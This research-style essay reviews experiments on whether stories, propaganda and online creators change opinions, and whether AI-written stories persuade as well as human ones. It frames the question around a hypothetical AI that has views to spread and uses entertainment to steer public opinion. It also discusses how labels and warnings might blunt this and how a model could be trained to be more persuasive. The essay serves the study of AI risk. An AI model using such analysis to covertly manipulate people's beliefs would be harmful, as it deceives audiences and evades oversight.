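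The randomised trial in Tanzania found that a radio drama moved HIV medicine up villagers' list of priorities, which makes it more credible that a drama can change the agenda. But "Mr Bates" had advantages that most fiction lacks. The story was true, the victims could give interviews, and the government could grant what they were asking for. News coverage carried the story to people who had not watched. BAFTA calls television with this much impact rare.

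### Which beliefs move?

Most of these findings make sense if a story's effect depends on what the audience already believe and what else they hear. Some parts of this explanation have much better support than others.

Party loyalty is the best-supported obstacle to persuasion. The Fox News viewers changed their minds about facts but not about their vote, and campaigns have more success with ballot measures than with general elections, but more than half of the ballot-measure estimates come from a single study of letters. Kalla and Broockman's theory also predicts more persuasion in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. However, Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements moved candidate ratings by 0.123 points less in the primaries than in the general election, although the difference was not statistically significant.

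Beliefs about unfamiliar issues are probably easier to change. This would explain why early campaigning works for a while, and why a 90-second drama could nearly double the share of Tanzanian villagers who recommended going to the police. The Fox News experiment also seems to fit, since voting by mail was a fairly new dispute in 2020 and climate change was not. But CNN also covered voting by mail heavily, so its viewers may have changed their minds on the subjects they heard most about. A direct test would show the same story to people who differ only in how much they know about the issue. An opinion formed from one story may also be easy to reverse with another.

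It is less clear that stories work especially well on views of groups the audience rarely meets. *Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* (2026) covers 155 articles and about 350,000 respondents. Favourable and hostile portrayals were weakly related to attitudes, though the relation was stronger for hostile ones. Total media use had no significant relation to attitudes. Drama trials don't settle the matter either, since the Tanzanian HIV drama did not reduce stigma. It is reasonable to suspect that viewers are easier to influence when they have never met the group, but these averages don't test that.

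Cultivation research and the Brazilian evidence give moderate support for the idea that entertainment changes beliefs about everyday life, such as how dangerous the streets are or how many children a successful family has. Such changes probably take years of similar programmes.

Personal experience may protect people from a story that contradicts it, as it perhaps did for the Rwandan listeners who did not accept their drama's lessons about violence and trauma. It may also strengthen the effect of a story that matches it. According to *Young People’s Voices and Science for Overcoming Toxic Relationships*, Gerbner's group claimed that television influences people about twice as much when it matches their own lives. The role of experience remains a conjecture, because the Rwandan evidence comes from one small trial and Gerbner's comparison, like the rest of cultivation research, has the problem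 of self-selected viewing.

Campaigns can persuade people despite active opponents. Most of the ballot measures in Kalla and Broockman's data were closely contested, and campaigns still gained about 3 points. Opponents matter more for the total effect on a population, because each side's gains offset the other's. "Mr Bates" had no such opposition, since all the main parties supported clearing the sub-postmasters and even the Post Office had apologised.

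If a drama about a contested policy became a hit, it would probably provoke opposition. Critics would attack it, and politicians might take sides. Viewers could then treat a question they had never thought about as a matter of party loyalty, which would make them harder to persuade. None of these experiments followed an issue through that change, so we can only guess how quickly it would happen.

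## How well does entertainment work for those who use it to steer opinion?

Most producers of popular entertainment mainly want an audience, but an AI with views to spread would be more like a government or campaign group that uses entertainment to change people's minds. Such groups have had mixed results, even though they might be expected to do better than an ordinary film studio because they can choose their subject, pay for talent and keep going for years. They can stir up feelings that people already have and shift some political views a little, but they often fail to win support for themselves, and entertainment sometimes helps their opponents.

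### Soft propaganda

Traditional state propaganda is stiff and full of slogans. Some political scientists think it is mainly meant to intimidate, because a government that can fill every channel with praise of itself shows citizens its power. Soft propaganda instead puts political messages into dramas, films, songs and viral videos that people might choose anyway. *Soft propaganda* (Lu, 2026) also applies the term to entertainment with no political message, since it can win attention and loyalty for a state-run outlet.

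In 2026, China's state-run Southeast TV announced it would air two Taiwanese dramas, the first Taiwanese content on a provincial satellite channel in more than a decade. Lingua Sinica's *Drama Diplomacy* describes this as part of a wider effort to win goodwill in Taiwan through popular entertainment, even as military tension rises. But governments may keep funding such projects whether or not they work, so experiments are better evidence of whether entertainment changes opinion.

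### Nationalist videos in China

For *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China real propaganda videos that focused on foreign violations of China's sovereignty. The videos came from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and state newscasts, and each had already drawn hundreds of thousands or millions of views.

The videos made people angrier and more hostile to foreigners. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War, so they would act on these feelings, at least when doing so was easy. When Mattingly and Yao questioned people again five to seven days later, those who had seen the videos still had stronger anti-foreign attitudes.

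The videos did not change people's opinions of the Chinese government's performance or their stated willingness to protest against it. This is not very surprising, since a clip about Japanese aggression gives viewers little information about how well officials run hospitals. People in an authoritarian state may also be careful when answering survey questions about their government, which could hide a real change.

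The clips were probably better than average propaganda, since they had already succeeded with the public. Chinese viewers have also heard about foreign aggression since childhood, so the videos may have revived old feelings more than they created new ones. The experiments therefore don't show that a drama could make people hostile to a country they had never thought about. They also don't show that the hostility would last longer than a week.

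### When a softer style loses readers

Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They collected 7.02 million posts by 96 state-owned media outlets and government accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, and estimate that the share of posts with "positive energy", such as stories of heroism and social harmony, rose from less than 5% in 2009 to about 21% in 2023.

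Zhang and Liu then ran two waves of experiments, with about 4,300 and 4,000 people, to test whether the softer style worked. Participants saw two headlines and said which article they would rather read, if either. In one pair, about 49% chose a serious headline about the government's campaign against poverty, which reported that all 832 poor counties had left the official poverty list. When the researchers replaced it with a livelier headline about a helicopter that helped build a road, only 24% chose that one.

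The two headlines differed in content as well as style. The serious one announced a national achievement, while the lively one told a small story about a single road, so some readers may have found the bigger news more interesting. But the lively headline failed to attract people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. Adding a headline about a meteor shower drew readers away from the article on poverty without increasing the share who wanted to read anything.

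In the next stage, each person read a randomly chosen article, regardless of their preference. Neither style made readers feel closer to the government. People who read a softer article about the government's anti-corruption campaign rated the government's warmth 1.3 points lower than those who read nothing, whose average was 63. The margin of error rules out a gain of much more than two points.

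Zhang and Liu also combined the two stages to estimate what would happen if people could leave an outlet they disliked. Their example is an outlet covering the Winter Olympics at a time when Chinese propaganda was critical of the United States. If it switched from serious to soft content, its audience's average rating of the United States would rise from 34 to 41 out of 100, the opposite of what the government wanted. They conclude that soft propaganda drives away the readers whom serious propaganda would have persuaded. But if the two estimates are independent, the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

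The Harvard-Yenching Institute published Zhang and Liu's working paper but removed it in January 2026 without giving a reason, so the paper's findings deserve extra caution.

The two studies of Chinese propaganda conflict less than their titles suggest, since neither found that soft propaganda improved people's opinion of the government. One tested for anger at foreigners and the other for warmth towards the state. They also used different media. Zhang and Liu tested headlines and short articles, but acknowledge that short videos, television and films might work better. *A Double-Soft Model* (2025), a study of Chinese propaganda that uses cuteness, found that soft videos increased young people's political support, at least in the short term.

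### West German television in East Germany

During the Cold War, about nine in ten East Germans lived where they could receive West German television. It showed them a richer and freer country, and programmes such as *Kontraste* reported critically on East German politics. Many people in the West expected this to weaken support for the communist government.

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested this expectation with once-secret survey data. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because a convinced communist might refuse to watch Western channels. They instead used a natural experiment: distance and hills blocked the signal in a few regions, most notably around Dresden, so people there could not watch these channels, whatever their politics.

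East Germans who could receive the Western television channels were happier with life in their country, and more supportive of its government, than those who could not. Kern and Hainmueller attribute this to people watching mainly for entertainment, which seems to have made life under the regime easier to bear.

Another possible explanation is that people around Dresden may have resented being unable to watch the Western films and shows that most of the country could. If so, the result would reflect their lack of popular entertainment more than any influence of the programmes. Either way, seeing an attractive rival society on screen did not turn East Germans against their government, although many had expected it to.

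Kern later argued that West German television did not help start the 1989 revolution either, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). Other researchers had thought that Western news helped protests spread by showing East Germans that earlier ones had succeeded.

Entertainment may also help China's government. Xia (2022), in *Amusing Ourselves to Loyalty?*, analysed a 2017 national survey of 2,347 people. When interest in variety shows was one standard deviation higher, satisfaction with conditions in China was about 19 percentage points higher and anti-Western feeling about 16 points higher. Xia suggests that light entertainment makes people less critical and so easier for state media to persuade, an explanation similar to the one proposed for Mediaset's influence in Italy.

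Contented people may also prefer light programmes, so instead of relying only on what people said they liked, Xia predicted their interest from how often people in each province searched online for four popular variety shows. This works only if provinces with more searches are similar to the others in everything else that affects political views, which is doubtful. People in richer provinces may search for shows more often and also have more reason to be satisfied. The estimate is also suspiciously large, at more than twice the gain of about 9 points that the average story in the randomised trials would produce in an evenly divided public.

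Xia's result is therefore much weaker evidence than the East German one. But both raise the possibility that entertainment with no political message helps whoever is already in charge. A producer who wants to change a society could instead make people more comfortable with the way it is.

### Following online creators for five months

The best test of deliberate persuasion through popular content comes from the United States. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the presidential election of 2024. All of them regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, most were encouraged to follow five online creators they did not already follow, from one of three groups:

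- The mostly apolitical creators made videos about subjects such as food, fashion and celebrities, along with comic sketches. A programme called the Better Internet Initiative paid them to add about ten videos a year on climate change, democracy, the economy or health. These videos were non-partisan but had a liberal outlook.
- The political creators commented on the news from a progressive and often partisan position. About 77% of their videos were political, compared with 20% for the mostly apolitical creators.
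- The non-political creators served as a placebo. They covered subjects such as travel, animals and comedy, and only about 10% of their videos touched on politics.

A control group received no recommendations. Another group got the Initiative's messages as short summaries by text message and email every two weeks.

Recommending creators had a limited effect on what people watched, so Chmel and colleagues offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. The questions avoided politics, so the quizzes themselves did not teach the message. The main results concern the quiz groups, who watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator over the whole period. Among people who received only recommendations, viewing increased by only about 30% as much as in the quiz groups.

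The table shows how far the quiz groups moved in a liberal direction, in standard deviations. Chmel and colleagues measured donations by asking people to divide $100 among liberal and conservative charities, and carried out 50 randomly selected choices.

| Creators and comparison group | Policy views, late October | Policy views, January | Donations, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly apolitical, against no creators | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.21 |
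| Mostly apolitical, against non-political creators | 0.15 | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Political, against no creators | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.15 |
| Political, against non-political creators | 0.12 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.13 |

Just before the election, people who followed progressive creators, whether political or mostly apolitical, were more liberal than the placebo group, who followed non-political creators. The placebo group had moved almost 0.1 standard deviations to the right, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap for the mostly apolitical progressive creators and four fifths for the political ones. Neither group that followed progressive creators had clearly changed its policy views compared with people who followed nobody new.

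The placebo group's shift is uncertain because it is only marginally significant. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes led people to spend more time on social media, where they saw content to the right of their own views, or conservative content that was unusually persuasive. If so, a video about animals can affect political views by keeping people on a platform where others are trying to persuade them. As in East Germany, the effect of entertainment may then depend on what surrounds it.

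The differences in policy views had disappeared by January, though the quizzes continued until late December. The donations are harder to dismiss. In the control group, 61% of people gave to a liberal cause, and the share was 13 points higher among those who followed mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among those who followed political ones. Chmel and colleagues think choosing a charity may reveal changes that complicated survey questions miss. But people paid for months to watch progressive creators might have guessed which charities the researchers wanted them to choose.

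The political creators also changed how their followers felt about the parties. Just before the election, these followers rated the Democrats about 0.13 SD more favourably than the placebo group did, and they were later six percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Chmel and colleagues are cautious about the voting result because they found no similar effect on votes for Congress.

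Five months of videos changed some opinions, but neither kind of creator made people more likely to vote, protest or take part in politics in other ways. Turnout was already unusually high in 2024, which left less room for an increase.

Some of the study's authors manage the Better Internet Initiative, so they had an interest in a good result. But those authors had no access to the data, and the team published its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. For many predictions, the team used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. With further statistical adjustments, the October differences from the placebo group fall to 0.11 and 0.10 SD, and both would narrowly miss statistical significance on the usual two-sided test.

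### Does trust make a political message more persuasive?

The two groups of progressive creators had similar effects on policy views and donations, even though the mostly apolitical group made far fewer political videos. Someone who watched a typical selection would have seen perhaps a dozen political videos from the mostly apolitical creators, or about fifty from the political ones. Chmel and colleagues conclude that each political video from a mostly apolitical creator was much more persuasive than one from a political creator.

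They attribute this to trust. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and the effects were largest among people who felt most connected to their creators. This fits the theory that viewers are less guarded in a parasocial relationship. After months of watching a creator talk about cooking, for example, they may be more willing to listen to that creator's video about health insurance.

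But the same pattern could arise without any difference in trust. If the first few videos on a subject do most of the persuading and later ones add little, political creators would look less persuasive per video because they made more videos. Many of the survey questions were about the four subjects that the Initiative had paid the mostly apolitical creators to cover, which may have favoured those creators. Agreeing with a creator may also lead people to trust that creator more.

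A fairer test would have the same creators make different amounts of political content. Chmel and colleagues considered a similar design, but it would have required many creators to change the videos their businesses depend on.

The text messages offer another comparison because they covered the same issues without a familiar face. People who received them gave 0.08 SD more to liberal causes than the control group, compared with 0.21 SD more for the mostly apolitical creators. In October, however, the text messages and the creators did not differ clearly in their effect on policy views. The quiz groups were also paid for their attention, unlike the text message group. Trust built through ordinary entertainment probably helps, but the experiment can't show how much.

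### What a deliberate aim adds

A producer who wants to steer opinion can choose subjects on which people are ready to change their views. The Chinese videos increased anger at foreign countries, where they met little resistance, but failed to improve opinions of the government. The importance of topic is less clear in the American experiment. Chmel and colleagues found no increase in donations to liberal climate groups and note that the creators discussed climate least. That could explain the result for the political creators, but the mostly apolitical creators made about as few videos on democracy as on climate, and their followers still gave more to liberal groups concerned with democracy.

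A determined producer can also repeat a message for longer than a commercial studio would find profitable. Brazil's novelas suggest that years of similar stories can matter, but there was little sign in the creators experiment that effects build up within a few months. Fifty political videos did not clearly change policy views more than a dozen did, and the October differences faded while people were still watching. Repetition might work mainly by keeping an audience until a suitable moment, such as an election. Many participants kept watching their creators after the payments stopped, so an audience attracted with money may stay for the content.

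The main drawback of a deliberate message is that people may leave when they notice it. Chmel and colleagues mention a study by Kim and York of Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the Israel-Hamas conflict began. Their loyal followers then became less engaged with them. In the creators experiment, people showed little reluctance to watch political creators. But a computer had matched the creators to participants' interests, and many participants were earning money from the quizzes, whereas real audiences can simply stop watching.

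This limits how openly a popular entertainer can campaign. A producer can put a few political messages among many ordinary stories, as the mostly apolitical creators did, without risking many viewers. More messages may add little persuasion and make the motive easier to see. But viewers can also leave without noticing a motive. Zhang and Liu's readers turned away from the livelier headline about poverty, although the serious one looked more like government propaganda. They may have found the livelier story less worth reading.

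## Are AI-made stories as persuasive as human ones?

People made the dramas, films and videos in the trials described so far, so those results show what an AI could do only if its stories are about as persuasive. In the few direct comparisons, AI stories were roughly as persuasive as human ones, but those comparisons used very short stories and models that are now several generations old. An AI limited to stories also couldn't use conversation, where researchers have found AI most persuasive.

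### Stories by people and by AI

In an early comparison, *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, write its own versions of stories used in earlier studies, working from descriptions of them. More than 2,000 people took part, according to Discover Magazine. The AI versions were generally about as persuasive as the originals. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, readers raised fewer objections to the AI version in two of the three experiments and about as many in the third. They were less absorbed in it in one experiment and equally absorbed in the other two.

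In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu says that AI is still worse than people at writing engaging stories. Only one of the three experiments clearly supports this. However, the human stories came from social science research, and a professional novelist might have set a higher standard.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used many more stories, so a few unusual texts are less likely to have determined the result. They asked 100 German students to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, they gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, the same 100 tasks. Then 380 people each read and rated one of the 200 stories before hearing any mention of AI. They enjoyed both kinds almost equally, rating the students' stories 4.89 out of 7 on average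 and ChatGPT's 4.94. But they found the students' stories more absorbing, by 0.21 SD (interval 0.01 to 0.41).

Pronouns may explain most of that gap. Words such as "I" and "me" made up 2.8% of the students' text but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's, and readers were more absorbed in stories with more personal pronouns. If so, telling ChatGPT to write in the first person might remove much of the gap.

The 0.21 SD loss in absorption should matter little for persuasion, though Appel and colleagues did not measure beliefs. Even if the correlation of 0.26 between absorption and belief were entirely causal, the loss would reduce the effect on beliefs by only about 0.05 SD.

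Other comparisons of AI and human stories also give mixed results on engagement. Appel and colleagues mention an experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. The Institute for Public Relations summarises a 2023 survey of 260 American adults, who were as emotionally engaged by an AI-written script as by a human-written one.

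Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that the best models' accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 54% in June 2024 to 93% in December 2025. Science scores are weak evidence of storytelling ability, but there is also evidence that models' prose has improved. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), writers with degrees in creative writing and college-educated general readers compared literary excerpts without knowing who had written them. Readers preferred the AI's work to that of expert human writers once the AI had trained on copyrighted books.

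These results make it unlikely that poor writing would limit how persuasive an AI's stories are, though better prose may not make a story much more persuasive. For a forecast, it seems reasonable to assume that an AI's short stories have the same average effect as human ones.

### When the AI's story is no better than a report

An AI that tells stories as well as a human may still not change minds on a familiar political issue. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) asked American parents to read about two possible climates in 2050, one after strong climate policies and one after weak ones. One group read a factual report. A second read the same content in letters an AI wrote in the voice of someone living in 2050. A third read letters in the voice of their own child, which included the child's name and other details.

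The letters made parents feel more for future generations, but support for climate policy was about the same in all three groups. Compared with the report, letters from a stranger changed support by −0.01 points on a seven-point scale, and letters from the child changed it by −0.05. Donations to a tree-planting charity were 3 to 4 percentage points more common after the letters, but chance could easily produce that difference. The letters also made the better future seem less likely, which might have worked against their message.

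Because the control group also read about climate policy, the experiment shows only that the letters did no better than plain facts, not that they had no effect. The result fits the pooled trials of dramas, in which stories had almost no advantage over plain messages in changing beliefs.

The groups may also no longer have been alike, because Powdthavee and colleagues counted only the 1,654 parents who read about both futures. Of these, 659 got the report, but only 515 and 480 were in the two letter groups. The letters may have put off some kinds of parent more than others.

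Putting an AI's words into video doesn't seem to make them much more persuasive either. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-made video about foreign policy with a long text, a long text with AI-made pictures, and a short text. The video changed policy views no more than the plain long text, and slightly less than the text with pictures. All three longer versions changed views more than the short text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites similar research on political messages, in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. But these clips presented a political case or situation to people who had agreed to take a survey. A drama might gain more from video, because it relies more on actors, music and faces, and because far more people will sit through a film than read a long text.

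### What happens when the audience knows

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-made content, so an AI's films might have to carry one. Researchers know more about how a label affects people's experience of a story than about how it affects the story's persuasiveness.

*Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) reports two experiments, with 325 and 489 people, in which humans wrote all the stories but some readers were told that an AI had written theirs. This made readers less absorbed in stories about contemporary life, such as a couple's last goodbye. Appel and colleagues put the difference at about 0.45 SD. The label made no difference to science fiction. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers doubt a machine can write convincingly about experiences it has never had, and a story set in an imagined future may raise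 that doubt less.

A newer study, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found a smaller penalty for the AI label, or none. In it, 254 Americans read a 200-word story by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Some saw a human author's name, some saw that an AI had written it, and some saw no author. Average ratings were 4.72 out of 7 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author, and chance could explain these differences. Readers thought a human had needed about two and a half hours to write the story and an AI about six minutes, but they enjoyed it nearly as much with the AI label. The study was too small to rule out a moderate penalty. It also excluded 43 people, one in seven of those recruited, because they could not remember the author line. A label would hardly affect such people outside an experiment.

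The best test of persuasion used arguments instead of stories. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four little-known policies, such as paying college athletes. Support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less when the message was labeled as AI-written than when it was attributed to a human expert, and 0.11 points more than when it had no label. Neither difference was significant, and the margins of error rule out the AI label reducing the gain by more than about 3 points compared with the human expert label, or 2 points compared with no label.

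*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that seems to conflict with this. People judged the same arguments less persuasive when an AI was named as the author. But those judgments are opinions about the arguments, and people can think poorly of a message that has persuaded them.

AI labels may weaken stories more than arguments. In Chu and Liu's experiments, the label made readers less absorbed and more inclined to object, and weakened the beliefs the story promoted. An argument based on evidence can persuade regardless of who wrote it, while a story depends more on the reader's willingness to go along with it. Gallegos and colleagues expected labels to reduce persuasion more for personal, human-sounding messages.

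If a label reduces absorption by 0.45 SD, the earlier arithmetic implies that it reduces a story's effect on beliefs by at most about 0.12 SD. That would be half the average effect of a story in the randomised trials. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the correlation is unlikely to be wholly causal and the newest study found little penalty.

Readers also suspect AI without being told it was used. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), 28% of readers suspected AI in texts that no AI had written, and up to 48% suspected it in AI-written stories. Their reactions varied widely when they learned the truth, and some were upset. In *PaperTok* (2026), 55% of viewers said that learning of the AI's role in the short science videos did not change their opinion, while 36% said they trusted the videos less.

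A warning about motives may protect people better than a label, because a viewer who knows only that an AI made a film has no particular reason to look for a message in it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped when people received it before talking to a model that was trying to change their views. This may not carry over to films, because the experiments used conversations about a stated topic, where people know what to be wary of, while the message in a two-hour film could be anywhere.

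### What an AI loses without conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Some participants conversed with an AI, while others only read a 200-word message it had written. On a 100-point scale, conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message for GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points further for GPT-4.5 (52% more). The messages must therefore have moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. On these figures, an AI that could not converse would keep roughly two thirds of its effect.

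An effect of seven points is still substantial. If answers on this scale have a standard deviation of about 30 points, that is 0.23 standard deviations, almost exactly the average effect of stories in the randomised trials.

The comparison also slightly favored the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, while the 200-word message takes about one minute to read. Some of the gap may therefore come from the amount of material rather than the AI's ability to reply. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models, but their comparison had the same weakness. Conversations with four models from 2025 raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video made by people. The video lasted a minute at most, whereas a film or series runs for hours.

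A storyteller may lose more persuasive power by giving up facts than by being unable to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, and the most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence. This added 2.29 points compared with telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. None of the other strategies, including storytelling, added more than 1.37 points. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion. When told to use facts, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate.

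A drama can't include 25 statistics about housing policy and remain entertaining, so allowing only stories would rule out the method that works best for current models, which is presenting many facts. But facts aren't equally important to every model. Chen and colleagues found that instructions to use them made GPT models less persuasive.

The effects of conversation also fade. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the effects of both AI and expert human persuaders shrank substantially within months. People can watch a series every week, but few would keep having long political arguments with an AI outside a paid study.

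### Why another study found no gap

By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a general message. In two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on politics in schools. Some people read a general message and some read one tailored to their background and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued its case or, as a counsellor might, drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. Most versions moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points. Tailoring did not clearly beat the general message either, and the counselling approach was often the weakest.

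The two studies can both be right. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation increases a message's effect by 41% to 52%, which would add only about 1 to 2 points to a message that moves people by 2.5 to 4. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points or more, so they might easily have missed a gain that small. Their messages also had smaller effects than Hackenburg's, probably because most Americans already have firm views on immigration, while many of the 707 British issues were less familiar.

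The conversations in the American study also lasted a few minutes at most, and the counselling version offered no new information. If facts account for much of the persuasion, a short conversation with few facts should have little advantage over a well-argued message. The British result is the better guide to what a long, well-informed conversation can do. The American result suggests that a single message is nearly as persuasive as a conversation on issues where people have already made up their minds.

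Tailoring a message to each person adds little to its persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person's views, and sometimes their age, sex and politics, and this added only 0.43 points on average. Argyle and colleagues could not have detected so small a gain. In the climate experiment, letters from the reader's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger. Showing everyone the same film therefore sacrifices very little persuasive effect.

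Taking part in a story may persuade people more than receiving one tailored to them. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story about their own future with an AI that suggested the next few words. The story was about a satellite cyberattack in one experiment and cuts to science funding in the other. Writing the story moved policy attitudes more than reading a fixed story by an expert did, by 0.54 SD on cybersecurity and 0.16 SD on science funding.

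The fixed stories had little effect. Compared with writing about an unrelated subject, they moved attitudes by only about 0.13 SD on cybersecurity and −0.06 SD on science funding, figures obtained by subtraction. The science funding figure is doubtful because the fixed story was about a girl cured of cancer, not funding cuts. But the cybersecurity result suggests that, on an unfamiliar issue, people who only watch a story may change their attitudes much less than people who help invent it.

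### Training a model to persuade

An AI could also become more persuasive with training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the effect of freely available models by 2.32 points. The effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a far larger commercial model.

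The average gain was only 0.63 points for the leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar to offer much choice. The developers' own training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.50 points. Making a model ten times larger would add an estimated 1.59 points.

In principle, the same method could choose between drafts of an episode. But it depends on measuring opinions before and after tens of thousands of exchanges. A conversation gives a result within minutes, whereas a series takes weeks to watch and may change people too slowly for a short survey to detect. Box-office figures and reviews would teach an AI to write what people enjoy, which is a different skill from persuading them. A rule that also kept survey results from the AI would make this training even harder, although the AI might learn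 something from published research or by testing drafts on simulated viewers. None of these experiments trained a model to write persuasive fiction, so any estimate of the gain would be a guess.

Most of this research measures opinions, and what changes people's opinions may not change what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with newer models made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, and the effects were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A story's shortage of facts may therefore matter less when the aim is to get existing supporters to act. But the experiments didn't compare these conversations with one-way messages, and the AI could ask each person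 to sign and respond to their hesitation, which a film can't do.

### No trial of a long AI-made series

No trial appears to have tracked people's beliefs while they chose to watch a long AI-made series over several months. In the German experiment, ChatGPT's stories averaged 318 words. Readers, who were usually paid, read each story once and answered questions straight away.

Neither of the closest studies tests whether AI-made stories change the beliefs of people who choose them. Chmel and colleagues followed Americans for five months, but human creators made the videos and many participants were paid to watch. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta and Antoniak, 2026) studied people who chose AI fiction. Over a third of the more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations it examined involved making fiction, and some users asked for variations on the same story over long periods. But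 these users directed the stories themselves, a small group of heavy users accounted for much of the activity, and the study didn't measure their beliefs.

A long series could be more or less persuasive than the short texts suggest. Viewers would have time to grow attached to the characters, but they might also get bored if the AI repeated itself. A 300-word story is too short for either to happen. Appel and colleagues cite a study by Doshi and Hauser in which stories written with AI help were more alike than those written without it. In Appel's own study, though, readers' reactions varied as much for ChatGPT's stories as for the students'.

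## Can AI-made entertainment win a mass audience?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers invited or paid the audience. An AI's films would have to compete with other entertainment for viewers, and even very persuasive films could not move national opinion much if few people watched them.

The best evidence on reach comes from China, where producers released an enormous number of AI-made serials in 2026. Together these serials reach hundreds of millions of people, but a single title rarely reaches more than a small part of the public.

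### Half a million micro-dramas

Micro-dramas are serials made for phone screens, with episodes that often last less than two minutes. The head of China's broadcasting regulator said in November 2026 that nearly 550,000 had gone online in the first ten months of the year, about 17 times as many as in all of 2025, and that AI had made more than 94% of them. *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* (Xu, 2026) calculates that this is about 1,800 new titles a day.

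In "AI-made" entertainment, people still choose the stories, steer the software and pick the best of many clips. The Chinese figures therefore show how willing audiences are to watch AI-generated pictures, but they are weaker evidence about stories that an AI invents by itself.

The 94% also depends on what counts as an AI drama. An industry body, the China Netcasting Services Association, counted 367,000 micro-dramas in the first half of the year, about 75% of them made with AI. The regulator later reported 430,000 titles up to the end of August, more than 90% of them AI-made. Xu shows that the two percentages can't both be right under one definition. Even if all 63,000 extra titles in the later count were AI-made, the AI share up to August would be only 78.6%.

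Xu suspects that the two bodies classify animated comic dramas differently. The association's figures show output without AI jumping from about 6,000 titles in the first quarter to 86,000 in the second. Live-action series can't explain that jump. The business journalists 乐, 吕 and 陈 report in *AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款* (2026) that producers released 1,934 live-action titles a month at the start of the year and 1,629 in June, or roughly 5,000 a quarter. The other 80,000 were presumably animated. If AI made most of those, the official figure is about right.

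### How much do people watch them?

The association also estimated that AI dramas drew only 4% of "core plays" in the first quarter, though they made up over 95% of new titles. Xu found no definition of core plays and treats the 4% as an order-of-magnitude figure. According to the research firm DataEye, AI titles outnumbered live-action ones by about fifty to one around the Spring Festival, but the live-action titles drew 25 times as many plays in total. That also gives AI about 4% of plays, but the match is so close that both figures may come from the same data.

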